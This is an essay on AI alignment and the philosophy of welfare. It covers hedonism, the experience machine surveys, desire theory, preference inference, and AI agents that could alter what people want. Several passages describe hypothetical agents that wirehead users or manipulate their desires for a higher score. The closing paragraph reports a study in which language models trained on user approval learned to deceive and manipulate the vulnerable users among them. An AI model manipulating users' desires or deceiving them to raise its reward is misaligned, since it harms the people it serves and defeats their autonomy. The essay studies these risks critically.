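# Whether people could accept an advanced AI's account of what is good for them

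## The question, and the difference between welfare and value

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most kinds of mental work about as well as people do, unlike older systems that did a single job such as playing chess. Definitions vary. The definition in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI was here. Neither gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and no test is generally accepted.

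Part of the trouble is that the term now conflates two things that Musser distinguishes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*: how many kinds of task a system can do, and how well it does them. A pocket calculator beats any human at arithmetic and can do nothing else. Breadth matters more than skill when the question is what benefits people. A program that translates letters needs almost no view of what makes a life go well, but a system that handles someone's money, fills their calendar and advises them on changing jobs constantly relies on one.

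In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) describe assistants that plan and carry out sequences of actions on a user's behalf. They think people may consult these assistants even when choosing life goals. Suppose a woman asks one to plan her year so that she gets more out of it. The assistant has to fit in overtime, exercise and Sunday lunch with a difficult brother, but there isn't enough time for everything. Any plan it returns will put some of these ahead of others, even if it never mentions "well-being" and the developers never considered such a choice.

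A well-known standard for chatbots is that they should be helpful, honest and harmless, and its proposers base it on human interests. Gabriel and colleagues object that the standard does not define "interest". A definition matters when a person's wishes conflict with, say, her long-term health, because one of the two must then take priority. Measuring people's well-being does not avoid the problem. The U-index, for example, measures how much time a person spends in an unpleasant state. An AI that developers scored on it would count a life as going well if it had few unpleasant hours, whatever else it contained. Gabriel and colleagues therefore want developers to be open about what they assume well-being to be.

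Even a developer who writes the assumptions down will cover only some of the cases. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that general principles rarely settle how they should be applied. According to the paper, the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial portion of the judgements about better and worse answers that developers use to train models. Many of the choices that matter therefore show up only in what a model does once people are using it. So an AI can have an implicit account of the good, meaning the view of what is good for people that its behaviour reflects, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The question is whether people could accept such an account once they saw it plainly.

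### What is good for a person

Welfare, or well-being, is what makes a person's life go better for her. Philosophers also call it prudential value. The definition concerns what is basically good for her, meaning good for her in itself. Other things are only derivatively good for her, through something else that they normally bring. Heathwood's *Happiness and Well-Being* gives the examples of winning the lottery and visiting the dentist twice a year. Both usually benefit people, but there is no benefit without the usual effects, as when a winner immediately loses all the money in a foolish investment or a dental patient has no teeth. The distinction matters for AI because derivative goods, such as income and hours of sleep, are the easy ones to count, and an AI could keep supplying them after they had stopped doing the person any good.

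Heathwood (2010), in *Welfare*, describes a person's welfare as what those who care about her look after. Stephen Darwall turns a similar idea into a definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry summarises. He suggests that for something to add to a person's welfare just is for it to be something one ought to want for her sake, insofar as one cares for her.

A person's welfare is what is good for her. What she values is everything she cares about for its own sake, including things that do not benefit her. For example, a retired teacher may care that the village school stays open after her death, and that her country keeps its promises, without thinking that either benefits her.

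Some things may be good without being good for anyone. If a world contained only a painting by Vermeer, and the painting was beautiful with nobody there to look at it, that world would have something good in it but no one who benefited. Heathwood gives a harsher example. If some people deserve to fare badly, their faring badly may improve the world while making their own lives worse. Welfarists disagree. They believe that a situation is good only if it is good for someone, and so that an AI that attended to the welfare of every creature would leave out nothing that mattered.

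G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that when I call pleasure good for me, the words "for me" add nothing, because I can mean only that the pleasure is good or that my having it is good. If Moore was right, there is no separate account of a person's good for an AI to get right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Moore assumed what he had to prove, namely that plain "good" is enough for every evaluative judgement. That reply seems fair, since people who give blood can easily tell a good thing to do from a thing that is good for them.

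T. M. Scanlon objected in 1998 that people manage well enough without the concept of welfare. Someone listens to a singer because she enjoys it, without adding that enjoyment raises her welfare. But she may well use the concept when more is at stake, such as when she is offered a highly paid job many miles from her friends, and an AI's advice would matter most in such decisions. Scanlon also doubts that anyone will ever explain what the different parts of welfare have in common or how to compare them. This objection is harder to answer, because an assistant that has to weigh overtime against Sunday lunch must compare them even without such an explanation.

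### A good life, and a life that is good for the one living it

High welfare is one way for a life to be good, and Heathwood distinguishes it from other ways with the example of Korva, a college student who loves meat. He stipulates that there are strong moral reasons against eating factory-farmed meat, and that she can get no other kind where she lives. In one future, she keeps eating meat, rarely thinks about it, and feels good about how she lives. In the other, she gives it up and stays convinced that she did right, but she enjoys her meals less, her friends and family tease her and she sees less of them, and her health suffers because she does not know how to eat well without meat. Heathwood expects readers to agree that the first life is better for Korva and the second is morally better, and he leaves open which she should choose.

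Heathwood adds meaning and excellence to the things other than welfare that give a person some reason to choose a life. A life can be meaningful at its owner's expense, and mastering the jazz trombone takes sacrifices that reduce the player's own well-being. So we can't infer that people lead good lives from the fact that they are well off. One survey ranked Boulder, Colorado, where Heathwood lives, as the happiest place in the United States. Its residents could be as well off as the survey suggests and still have lives that are morally corrupt or meaningless.

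Aristotle would have disputed the verdict on Korva, since he held that virtue is itself good for the virtuous person. On his view, the second Korva gains something that Heathwood's description leaves out. But "good for her" and "morally good" are still different ideas, and it takes an argument to show that being morally good is good for her.

Heathwood built Korva's case to give a clear answer, but other cases are less clear. Suppose Ana leaves an easy job to nurse her dying father for three years. She expects to be less happy, and afterwards she would choose it again. Her willingness to repeat the choice is evidence of what she values, but it doesn't settle whether the choice was good for her. She may value her father's comfort for his sake and see her lost happiness as a sacrifice. Or she may think those years were the best thing in her own life, in which case she made little or no sacrifice.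 An AI that looked after only her happiness might have advised her to keep the job and pay for a nurse. Even if its forecast was perfectly accurate, Ana could still have felt that it didn't answer her question.

### What an AI could aim at

Welfare is only one target that developers could build or train an AI to bring about. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) lists six targets, moving from each to the next because of a flaw in the earlier one.

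1. Instructions: the AI does what a person tells it to do, to the letter, which is how King Midas came to turn everything he touched into gold.
2. Expressed intentions: the AI does what she meant, which would have spared Midas but still depends on her having formed a sensible intention and conveyed it.
3. Revealed preferences: the AI does what her behaviour shows she prefers, so she need not tell it anything, though her behaviour also records her addictions and her mistakes.
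4. Informed or ideal preferences: the AI does what she would want if she were rational and informed, which corrects the mistakes but leaves her aims as they are, even an aim of harming herself.
5. Interests, or well-being: the AI does what is best for her, objectively speaking, and so would not help her to harm herself even if she wanted it to.
6. Values: the AI does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that, which brings in other people's claims and things such as the natural world that her interests may not cover.

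In the month before she resigns, Ana's instruction is to draft a letter to her employer, and her intention is to be free to look after her father. Her past behaviour might well suggest that she would rather stay in her job, if she has always taken the comfortable option, but Gabriel notes that observed choices are a poor guide to situations that rarely arise. What she would want if fully informed depends on how she would react to knowing what three years of nursing are like. Leaving may be against her interests even though it fits her values.

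Gabriel does not think that interests can be the whole target. Theft may be in a person's interest, and scapegoating someone may be in a society's, but that doesn't make either act right. These objections concern what people owe to one another. Ana's case shows a different problem, because an AI could fail her without wronging anyone else if it assumed that she cared only about her own welfare. Gabriel argues that his sixth target can take in the full range of things people care about. But he defines it by what an AI morally ought to do, and much of what people value, such as a football club or a half-finished dictionary of a dying dialect, has little to do with morality. Here, "what a person values" includes such things as well.

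### Whether the account is correct, and whether people could endorse it

Theories of welfare come in three main families. According to hedonism, only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go better for the person living it. According to desire theory, a person's life goes better to the extent that what she desires comes about. According to objective list theory, certain goods, such as friendship and knowledge, benefit a person whether or not she wants them. Whether Ana gave up any of her own good can depend on which theory is correct.

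One response is to avoid choosing between the rival theories. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which proposes that AI should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, recommends treating flourishing as an interplay of the elements that those theories single out. This is a sensible enough way to do research, but the AI still has to choose when it gives advice. When Ana asks for advice, the elements support different answers, and whatever the AI recommends gives more weight to some elements than to others.

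We can ask whether an account of what is good for people is correct, and also whether people could endorse it. A person endorses an account of her good if she approves of it after considering it, without having been manipulated into approving. People may be unable to endorse an account even if it is correct. Gabriel argues this about morality. Following John Rawls, he says that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, evidence and reason alone would probably not persuade everyone of it, because reasonable people differ about how to live. Building the theory into powerful AI would then impose it on those who disagreed, and could end in domination. Much the same holds for welfare. Suppose that hedonism is true and an AI has established this. Ana could follow every step of its reasoning about her lost happiness and still refuse to let it plan her life on that basis.

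The fact that people endorse an account does not prove it correct either. Gabriel quotes Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had little opportunity and little hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than others. Such people might sincerely endorse an account of their good that includes far too little.

A person could also accept an AI's account of her good and still object to the AI acting on it. Ana, for example, may agree that she would be happier at her desk and still think the decision was hers. Paternalism is overriding or steering someone's choice for her own good, and no theory of welfare justifies it on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry allows that someone could hold a highly elitist view of what benefits people and still strictly forbid interfering with how they live.

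How much people disagree about welfare is debatable. Gabriel thinks the disagreement is fairly narrow, since most people accept some core elements of welfare, such as health, security, education and relationships. Heathwood likewise finds no serious dispute that things such as peace, health and knowledge promote well-being, only about why they do. This agreement may be enough for much of what an assistant does, since nobody needs a theory of welfare to approve of a reminder to take antibiotics. But when the agreed goods compete, only a view about why they matter can settle how much of one is worth giving up for another. Ana, for example, had to weigh an easy job and her own happiness against her father.

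## Happiness as the AI's target

Of the three families of theories, hedonism is the easiest to turn into a rule that a machine could follow. It holds that a person's welfare is the sum of how pleasant each moment of her life is, with pain counted as negative. The AI would estimate this sum for each available plan and choose the plan with the highest total. Hedonists use "pleasure" broadly, to include contentment and absorption in a crossword as well as the enjoyment of ice cream.

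*The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2020) includes two arguments for hedonism. Agony is bad in the first instance because of how it feels, and it seems strange that something could affect how well a person's life goes if she never feels its impact. Philosophers call the idea behind the second argument the experience requirement. Bramble makes it the main reason for being a hedonist in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016), but admits that the theory has relatively few advocates nowadays.

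In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham described how to weigh the pleasures and pains an act causes. The value of a pleasure to one person depends on how intense it is, how long it lasts, how certain it is and how soon it will come. To judge an act, one also considers how likely its pleasures are to lead to further pleasures (fecundity) and how unlikely they are to lead to pains (purity). One then adds up all the pleasures on one side and all the pains on the other. If the act affects several people, one repeats the sum for each of them and combines the results. Bentham did not expect anyone to do this before every decision, only to keep it in mind, but an AI with good forecasts could do it every time.

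### Sixty years at +2

Suppose a woman has sixty years left to live, and her life will average +2 a year on a scale from −10 to +10. Her remaining years score 60 × 2 = 120. The AI could instead put her in a simulation that she would believe was real, where she would average +9 for the same sixty years and score 540. An AI that follows the rule therefore chooses the simulation.

The margin is wide enough that the agent would make some alarming trades. It would give up her sixty ordinary years for fourteen in the simulation, which score 126. It would also accept a simulation that had a one in four chance of working and would otherwise kill her instantly and painlessly, since the expected score would still be 135. The numbers are invented, but the choice hardly depends on them, because any simulation that is more pleasant than her real life and lasts as long will score higher.

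The same arithmetic applies to drugs. A drug that gives a man five years at +9 and then ten years of illness and craving at −5 before it kills him scores −5 in all, so the agent would keep him away from it. But a drug with no side effects that kept him at +9 for sixty years would score 540, the same as the simulation. The agent would therefore reject heroin only because of the illness, the craving and the early death, and a capable AI might be able to remove all of them. More generally, *Happiness, Psychology, and Degrees of Realism* extends hedonism to every state that the brain's pleasure areas produce, whatever activates those areas.

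If that is right, the agent has no reason to stop at simulations. It included mountains and love affairs in the simulated life only because they produced pleasure. If an electric current in the right part of the brain produced +10, sixty years of it would score 600, and the agent would drop the simulated experiences. People who write about AI call this wireheading, which means stimulating the brain's reward system directly instead of through the activities that normally excite it.

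No AI can offer anyone sixty years of this, but the rule gives the same kind of answer about a single evening. If two hours with a difficult brother would average −1 for pleasure and two hours of a well-designed game would average +3, an assistant that added up pleasure would suggest the game, unless it predicted that the visit would lead to enough pleasure later to make up the difference.

Hedonists have tried to improve on the plain sum. John Stuart Mill held that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by almost everyone who knows both. Wireheading might well fail that test against a life of poetry and friendship. But the test only compares pleasures, and a simulation can supply the pleasure of writing a great poem as easily as the pleasure of eating cake. Applying Mill's test would therefore change what the woman experiences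 in the simulation, but she would still be inside it.

Another problem is that the sum doesn't depend on the order of good and bad times. A life in which happiness rises steadily from 0 to +4 over sixty years scores 120, and so does one in which it falls steadily from +4 to 0. Robert Nozick thought that most people would prefer the rising life for themselves and their children, even if it contained somewhat less total happiness. That seems right, and it counts against the formula. But the agent could add a bonus for lives that improve, and then simulate such a life.

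### Nozick's experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asked readers to imagine almost exactly this offer. Neuropsychologists can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached. You choose your experiences from a large library. Once inside, you believe they are really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. In Nozick's 1989 version, you enter for life and forget having made the choice.

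Nozick did not number the steps of his argument, but it can go like this:

1. If hedonism is true, a life is good for the person living it only to the extent that it feels good from the inside.
2. Life in the machine would feel better from the inside than any life she could have outside it.
3. So if hedonism is true, life in the machine would be better for her.
4. Most people who think about the offer would refuse it, even if they accepted that the machine worked and that nobody depended on them.
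5. The best explanation of their refusal is that something besides experience, such as contact with reality, helps to make a life good for the person living it.
6. So hedonism is probably false.

Nozick suggests what people might want besides pleasant experiences. They want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and somebody who has floated in a tank for years is not brave, kind or witty. They also want contact with a world that people did not make. In his everyday example, few parents would wish their child a very satisfying life in which the friends who praised her paintings laughed at her behind her back, her husband was secretly unfaithful and her children detested her, even if she never found out.

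The fifth step is the weak one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that even if most people care about reality, it does not follow that reality is good for anyone, so the argument has to rest on the best explanation of why people care. But people may refuse the machine for the sake of things they value that do not benefit them, and Nozick, who writes of what "matters to us", does not separate these things from what is good for us. A hedonist can therefore accept that every refusal is sincere and still hold that the machine would have been better for the people who refused. This reply may save hedonism as a theory of welfare, but it does not make hedonism acceptable as an AI's only target, because those people would still not want to enter the machine.

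### What people choose when the story changes

Nozick assumed that most readers would refuse to enter the experience machine. Researchers have since asked people, and the answers vary a great deal with the version of the story they are given. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's 1974 version to first-year marketing and philosophy students. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* from 2020 include philosophers' answers to the bare question "would you enter?"

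Felipe De Brigard reversed the story in 2010. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked undergraduates to imagine a visitor who apologises for a mix-up, tells them they have spent their whole lives plugged into a machine, and asks whether they would like to be unplugged. He told some students nothing about the real life that awaited them. He told others that they were really inmates of a maximum security prison, or multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

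In De Brigard's stories, though, the machine is the familiar option, so a preference for the familiar would favour the machine. Weijers therefore wrote a story about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for good, and the students had to say which would be best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on anyone else. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) kept Boris but made him equally happy either way. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked online workers in the United States what would be best for themselves. One version added that all their family and friends had already gone into separate machines.

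| Study | Story | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 2013 | Nozick's original | 79 students | 16% |
| PhilPeople, 2020 | "Would you enter?" | 1,642 philosophers | 13% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Already inside; real life unknown | 24 students | 46% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Already inside; really in prison | 24 students | 87% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Already inside; really rich in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
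| Weijers, 2013 | Boris, happier in the machine | 82 students | 55% |
| Rowland, 2017 | Boris, equally happy either way | 81 online workers | 10% |
| Weijers, 2018 | Best for yourself | 140 online workers | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | The same, with family and friends in their own machines | 101 online workers | 68% |

De Brigard's students were less keen to leave the machine than Nozick's readers are to stay out of it, so contact with reality does not seem to be the deciding factor. De Brigard concluded that people mostly prefer the life they already have, whether it is real or not. Psychologists call this preference status quo bias when it is irrational. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, defends the same view, adding that people may also be avoiding risk and that some find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

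However, status quo bias can't explain everything. The share who would stay in the machine fell from 87% when the alternative was prison to 50% when it was Monaco, although the machine was the status quo both times. The groups were so small that each student accounts for about four percentage points. Weijers's intermediate stories help divide up the 40-point difference between Nozick's original and the Boris story. About 16 points came from tidying up distracting details, 12 from asking about a stranger, and only 12 from evening out the status quo.

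Rowland explains the Boris result differently, suggesting that people may think reality and pleasure are both good for Boris, but that this much extra pleasure outweighs the good of reality. This would also explain why more of De Brigard's students wanted to leave for a life in Monaco than for one in prison. When Rowland removed the difference in pleasure, 73 of the 81 people chose reality for Boris. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that they could not answer that the two lives were equally good, as a hedonist would. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 gave an explanation along those lines. The encyclopedia's better objection is that Boris loses no pleasure by living in reality. Anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality is good for him should therefore choose it, so we learn little from the result about how much people would give up for reality.

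The 2018 survey suggests that people value reality largely because of the other people in it. Both versions promised enhanced copies of the respondents' favourite people inside the machine, yet acceptance was 26 points higher when the real people were already out of reach. Hindriks and Douven (2018) found a shift of similar size when they replaced the machine with a pill. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% chose pleasure from a machine and 53% chose it from a pill. But the pill changes only how a person feels. She still sees the real world and meets her real friends, so someone who cares about both could take it with fewer reservations.

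Hedonists have other explanations for the refusals, one being that many people do not accept the thought experiment as described. About a third of the students who turned down Nozick's original offer gave reasons that its rules excluded, such as that the machine might malfunction. Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found failures to imagine the case as described among 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople. Some of the philosophers said they could not ignore their husband and son. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgements also distort the comparison between a real life and an identical simulated one, since only the real life benefits anyone else.

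*In Defense of Happiness* (Silverstein, 2000) argues that our wish to stay in touch with reality comes from the pursuit of pleasure, because pleasure shapes all our desires. This is hard to believe without independent evidence. People who turn down the most pleasure anyone has ever offered them look like counterexamples, and Silverstein has to explain them away by attributing a hidden motive to them.

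The studies also ask different questions, either whether people would enter or what would be best for them. A woman might refuse to enter for her children's sake even if she thought entering would be best for herself, so her refusal may not reflect her view of her own welfare. The editors of the philosophers' survey later wondered, in PhilPeople's *Editors' thoughts*, whether they should have asked if entering was rational. The change of question may explain some of the difference between 16% and 42%, although the students and the online workers were also different sorts of people.

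These percentages cannot establish whether hedonism is true. Weijers concludes only that the Boris story gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience matters. The surveys are better evidence of what people could endorse. In the 2018 version with the families gone, which is very favourable to the machine, 32% still thought that they should stay out, but an AI that added up pleasure would plug them in anyway.

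### Bliss without consent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected happiness as the sole target in his 2007 essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. He describes a conversation with the futurist Gregory Stock, who expected pills to replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky said he would not take one. Stock answered that the pills would be so much better that the real thing could not compete, and Yudkowsky replied that he would then make sure never to start. He values the joy of discovery, but he also wants the discovery to happen, and he sees no reason why everything he cares about should reduce to a single thing.

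By contrast, *Welcome to Heaven*, a 2010 post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that what people get out of exploring and creating is an enjoyable mental process, which an AI able to rewire brains could produce directly and with fewer resources. On this view, people's horror of wireheading is left over from a world in which they had to explore and create to survive, and they would no longer need that horror once an AI had dealt with all the dangers.

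The participants then discussed whether an AI should do such things to people without their consent. One imagined a virus that would spread silently and repair a gene for smoking addiction in everyone, willing or not, with no other effects. This participant would release it and take responsibility if nobody could make a version that did not spread. Another asked what would happen if some smokers did not want to stop and would have more pleasure over their lives by staying addicted. Someone who cares only about total pleasure would then have to leave those smokers alone, and would have to infect them with addiction if they had been born without it.

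Hedonism, like any other theory of welfare, does not by itself justify forcing anything on anyone. But if pleasure is the agent's only target, consent matters only for its effects on pleasure. Few people seem to want the future such an agent would aim for. Inglis (2021) asked participants at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that gives constant, heroin-like pleasure with no simulated world. Only 5.3% said it was a good future that we should want to bring about. The figure is weak evidence about welfare, because some participants may have been judging the arrangement morally, or may have found the idea disgusting or dull. It is better evidence about whether people would accept an AI working towards such a future.

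### What the agent would do for Ana

Suppose Ana's easy job would have kept her at +2 for the three years she spent nursing her father, while nursing put her at −1. Nursing then lowered her total by nine points. The agent would also count the guilt she would have felt if she had stayed at work. It would advise her to keep the job if the guilt took away 0.2 points a year for the next thirty years, or six in total, but to nurse her father if it took away 0.4 points a year, or twelve in total.

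The agent might well give Ana the advice she wanted, but it would do so to spare her the guilt. If a harmless pill could remove the guilt, the agent would recommend the job and the pill, even if she explained that she thinks those years were the best thing in her life. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* gives the similar example of a painter who is poor, miserable and convinced that painting is the best life for him. Hedonism implies that he would be better off as an accountant if that made him happier, whatever he thinks. The paper, though sympathetic to hedonism, quotes Peter Railton's remark that a conception of someone's good would be "intolerably alienated" if that good could fail to engage the person at all.

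If the agent could use a simulation, it would not have to choose between the job and Ana's father. It could put Ana in a tank where she seemed to be nursing him and her pleasure scored +9 a year. If it counted his pleasure too, it could put him in another tank with a simulated daughter at his bedside. If Ana heard about the plan beforehand and objected, the agent would count only the few minutes of displeasure she felt.

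## Satisfied desires as the AI's target

An agent that aimed to satisfy desires would not put Ana and her father in separate tanks. Ana wants to nurse her father, and in a tank she would only seem to be nursing him, so she would not get what she wants, however pleasant the experience was. Heathwood (2015) explains in *Desire-Fulfilment theory* that a desire is fulfilled if and only if the thing desired happens. The person need not know about it or feel anything.

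Desire theory in its simplest form, as Heathwood states it, also counts frustration: wanting something that does not come about makes a person's life go worse. Most desire theorists add that stronger desires count for more. The theory can explain why people turn down the experience machine. It also answers Railton's complaint about alienation, because a person's good consists of things that she herself wants. (Whether a wish about somebody else's life can benefit her is disputed.)

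According to Heathwood's chapter, welfare economists at first placed ultimate value in states of mind and used desires to measure them. Later economists dropped the states of mind and treated the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself. John Harsanyi called this "preference autonomy" and wrote that, in deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

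AI researchers have similar reasons. Preferences can be collected as data, such as which of two answers a person picks, and developers who train an AI on them seem to avoid having to decide how anyone should live. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) finds that the developers of most systems in wide use assume that matching people's preferences will also match their values.

### From choices to preferences to welfare

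A supermarket can record that a customer bought oat milk. To draw a conclusion about her welfare from that record, we have to infer first that she preferred oat milk to the alternatives, and then that getting what she preferred made her better off.

AI researchers usually make the first inference by assuming that people choose what they prefer, with some random error. The standard formula, known as Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a choice c proportional to exp(β × U(c)), where U(c) is how much the person expects to get out of c and β is how reliably she picks the better option. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best option.

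Suppose a man picks tea over coffee on 73 mornings out of 100. The formula fits if β is 1 and tea is worth 1 more to him than coffee. It fits equally well if β is 0.1 and tea is worth 10 more, in which case he cares a great deal about tea but is bad at choosing it. It even fits if β is −1 and tea is worth 1 less, in which case he tends to choose what he likes less. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, cite a proof that a bias towards simpler explanations does not rule out hypotheses like the last one. They suggest assuming instead that people make sensible use of limited time and memory, and giving more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer. That seems reasonable, but it is an assumption about people that we can't infer from their choices.

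Human errors are also systematic. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of evidence that people form their preferences while answering questions about them. In a classic experiment, people liked a medical treatment better when told how many patients survived than when told how many died, although the probabilities were the same. The same problem affects people who collect preferences to train AI. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that changing the wording of a question about which of two vehicle routes people preferred caused a significant shift in preferences that the researchers had not intended.

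Sometimes a person may have no preference between two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither, without regarding them as equally good. In two experiments that Li describes, about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow.

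The second inference, from preference to welfare, can fail even when the AI knows exactly what someone wants. A hiker drinks from a stream because she believes the water is clean, and is ill for a week. *The problem of defective desires* (Heathwood, 2005) defends the desire theory against cases involving ill-informed, irrational, pointless or artificially aroused desires. It argues that each kind is either not really defective or defective in a way the theory can accommodate. A desire theorist can say, for instance, that the drink satisfied one desire but frustrated many others over the following week. Many philosophers disagree, including James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes as calling the objection to counting people's actual desires "overwhelming". Many theorists therefore count only the desires a person would have if she were well informed, which would give the AI a different target.

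Addiction is harder to handle, because an addict may know all the facts. In *Which Desires Are Relevant To Well‐being?*, Heathwood (2019) distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it, and argues that only genuine attraction matters for welfare. On this view, a man who lights his fortieth cigarette of the day with no enthusiasm gains nothing from it. This is plausible, but it gives up the connection to observed choice that made the theory appealing to economists, since the man's purchases would look the same whether or not he was genuinely attracted to smoking. Some addicts are also strongly attracted to the drug while the craving lasts, so the distinction doesn't exclude their desires.

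People's desires also adapt to deprivation, as Sen observed and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum has argued too. Suppose a girl in a village where girls don't go to school badly wants to go. By thirty she has stopped wanting it. She wants a dry house and a polite husband, and has both. Desire theory implies that her life improved when she gave up on school, because a strong frustrated desire went away and nothing else changed. An AI that asked her what she wanted would find nothing missing. People also adapt in ways that nobody regrets, as when a runner loses a leg and comes to love swimming. But the pattern of desires can be the same in both cases, so something outside the theory has to explain why the girl's adaptation is sad.

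### Four theses about preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the dominant approach to AI alignment "preferentist", and divide it into four theses that people often hold together.

1. *People act, more or less, so as to satisfy their preferences, and a utility function (a score for each outcome) can represent those preferences.* Besides the biases and gaps already described, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a preference is only a ranking of two options. It leaves out the person's reasons for the ranking, so it is a poor guide to what she would want in a new situation.
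2. *A rational agent maximises expected utility, and people should design and analyse AI systems on that basis.* The usual defence is that anyone who did otherwise would be open to a series of trades that left her worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that someone who cannot rank two jobs escapes the trap if she never accepts an offer that is worse than one she has already turned down. They add that maximising expected utility is often too hard to compute, and that the theory is silent about which preferences are worth having.
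3. *An AI that serves one person should satisfy her preferences as far as it can.* They object that preferences depend on the context and on other people, and that they change over time, so it is unclear which ones the AI should satisfy.
4. *An AI that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.* Harsanyi proved that if everyone involved, including the AI, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, and the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that we can compare the strength of preferences between people in the way this requires. They also argue that no machine could feasibly do the calculation, and that no developer has an incentive to build an impartial one.

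A desire theorist can give up most of this. A theory of what benefits people does not require them to choose well or obey the axioms, and how to combine different people's interests is a separate question. But the objection to the third thesis also applies to desire theory. If a woman benefits only by getting what she wants, and her wants change over time, the theory has to specify which wants count.

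Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose treating preferences as evidence of what people value, and having a general-purpose assistant aim to be a good assistant. Such an assistant would admit what it does not know about a user's values, leave hard choices to the user, and let the user's values grow without manipulating them. Many people could probably endorse this. However, it depends on a distinction between manipulating someone's values and letting them grow, and the user's preferences alone cannot supply that distinction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe how, without it, an assistant that scores itself on how well it carries out its current instructions, and aims for a high total score, has an incentive to persuade its user to give it easier instructions.

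### An agent that can change what people want

Suppose a woman wants to publish a novel. Her desire has a strength of 10, and the agent puts her chance of success at 0.3, so leaving her alone has an expected score of 10 × 0.3 = 3. The agent could instead spend several months persuading her to want to finish jigsaw puzzles. That desire would have a strength of 8, but the agent could make certain that she satisfied it, for a score of 8 × 1 = 8. If the agent scores each outcome by the desires she has when it occurs, replacing her desire scores higher than leaving her alone. If it scores both outcomes by her original desire, replacement scores lower, at 0, because she stops writing.

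These sums leave out frustration. If an unsatisfied desire counts against her as much as a satisfied one counts for her, leaving her alone scores 3 − 7 = −4, and the agent's margin grows from 5 points to 12. Judged by her original desire, replacement now scores −10, which is worse than the −4 for leaving her alone.

The agent is not limited to jigsaws. If it can weaken one desire, it can probably strengthen another, and the best plan under this rule is to give her an overwhelming desire for something that will happen anyway, such as the sunrise. This is the desire theorist's version of wireheading, and it might require only patient, persuasive conversation instead of electrodes.

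Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model the problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, the usual model of an AI that learns by trial and error. The process has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The AI looks for the policy, or way of choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

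Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition rule becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads from world s and cognitive state θ to world s′ and cognitive state θ′. Each θ has its own reward function, so two versions of the same person can score the same event differently. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every version of the person that the AI could bring about.

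Their simplest example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, two exposures total zero, and over three or more steps the best policy is always to convert him. We can't tell from the scores alone that the original Bob is right, because the same scores could describe a man who hates his first piano lesson and loves all the later ones. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a case may not settle which version of the person should count.

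There is some evidence that AI systems already behave like this. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that language models trained to win approval from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with the rest. Because the users were simulated, the experiment measures what the training rewards, not how easily real people are manipulated or deceived.

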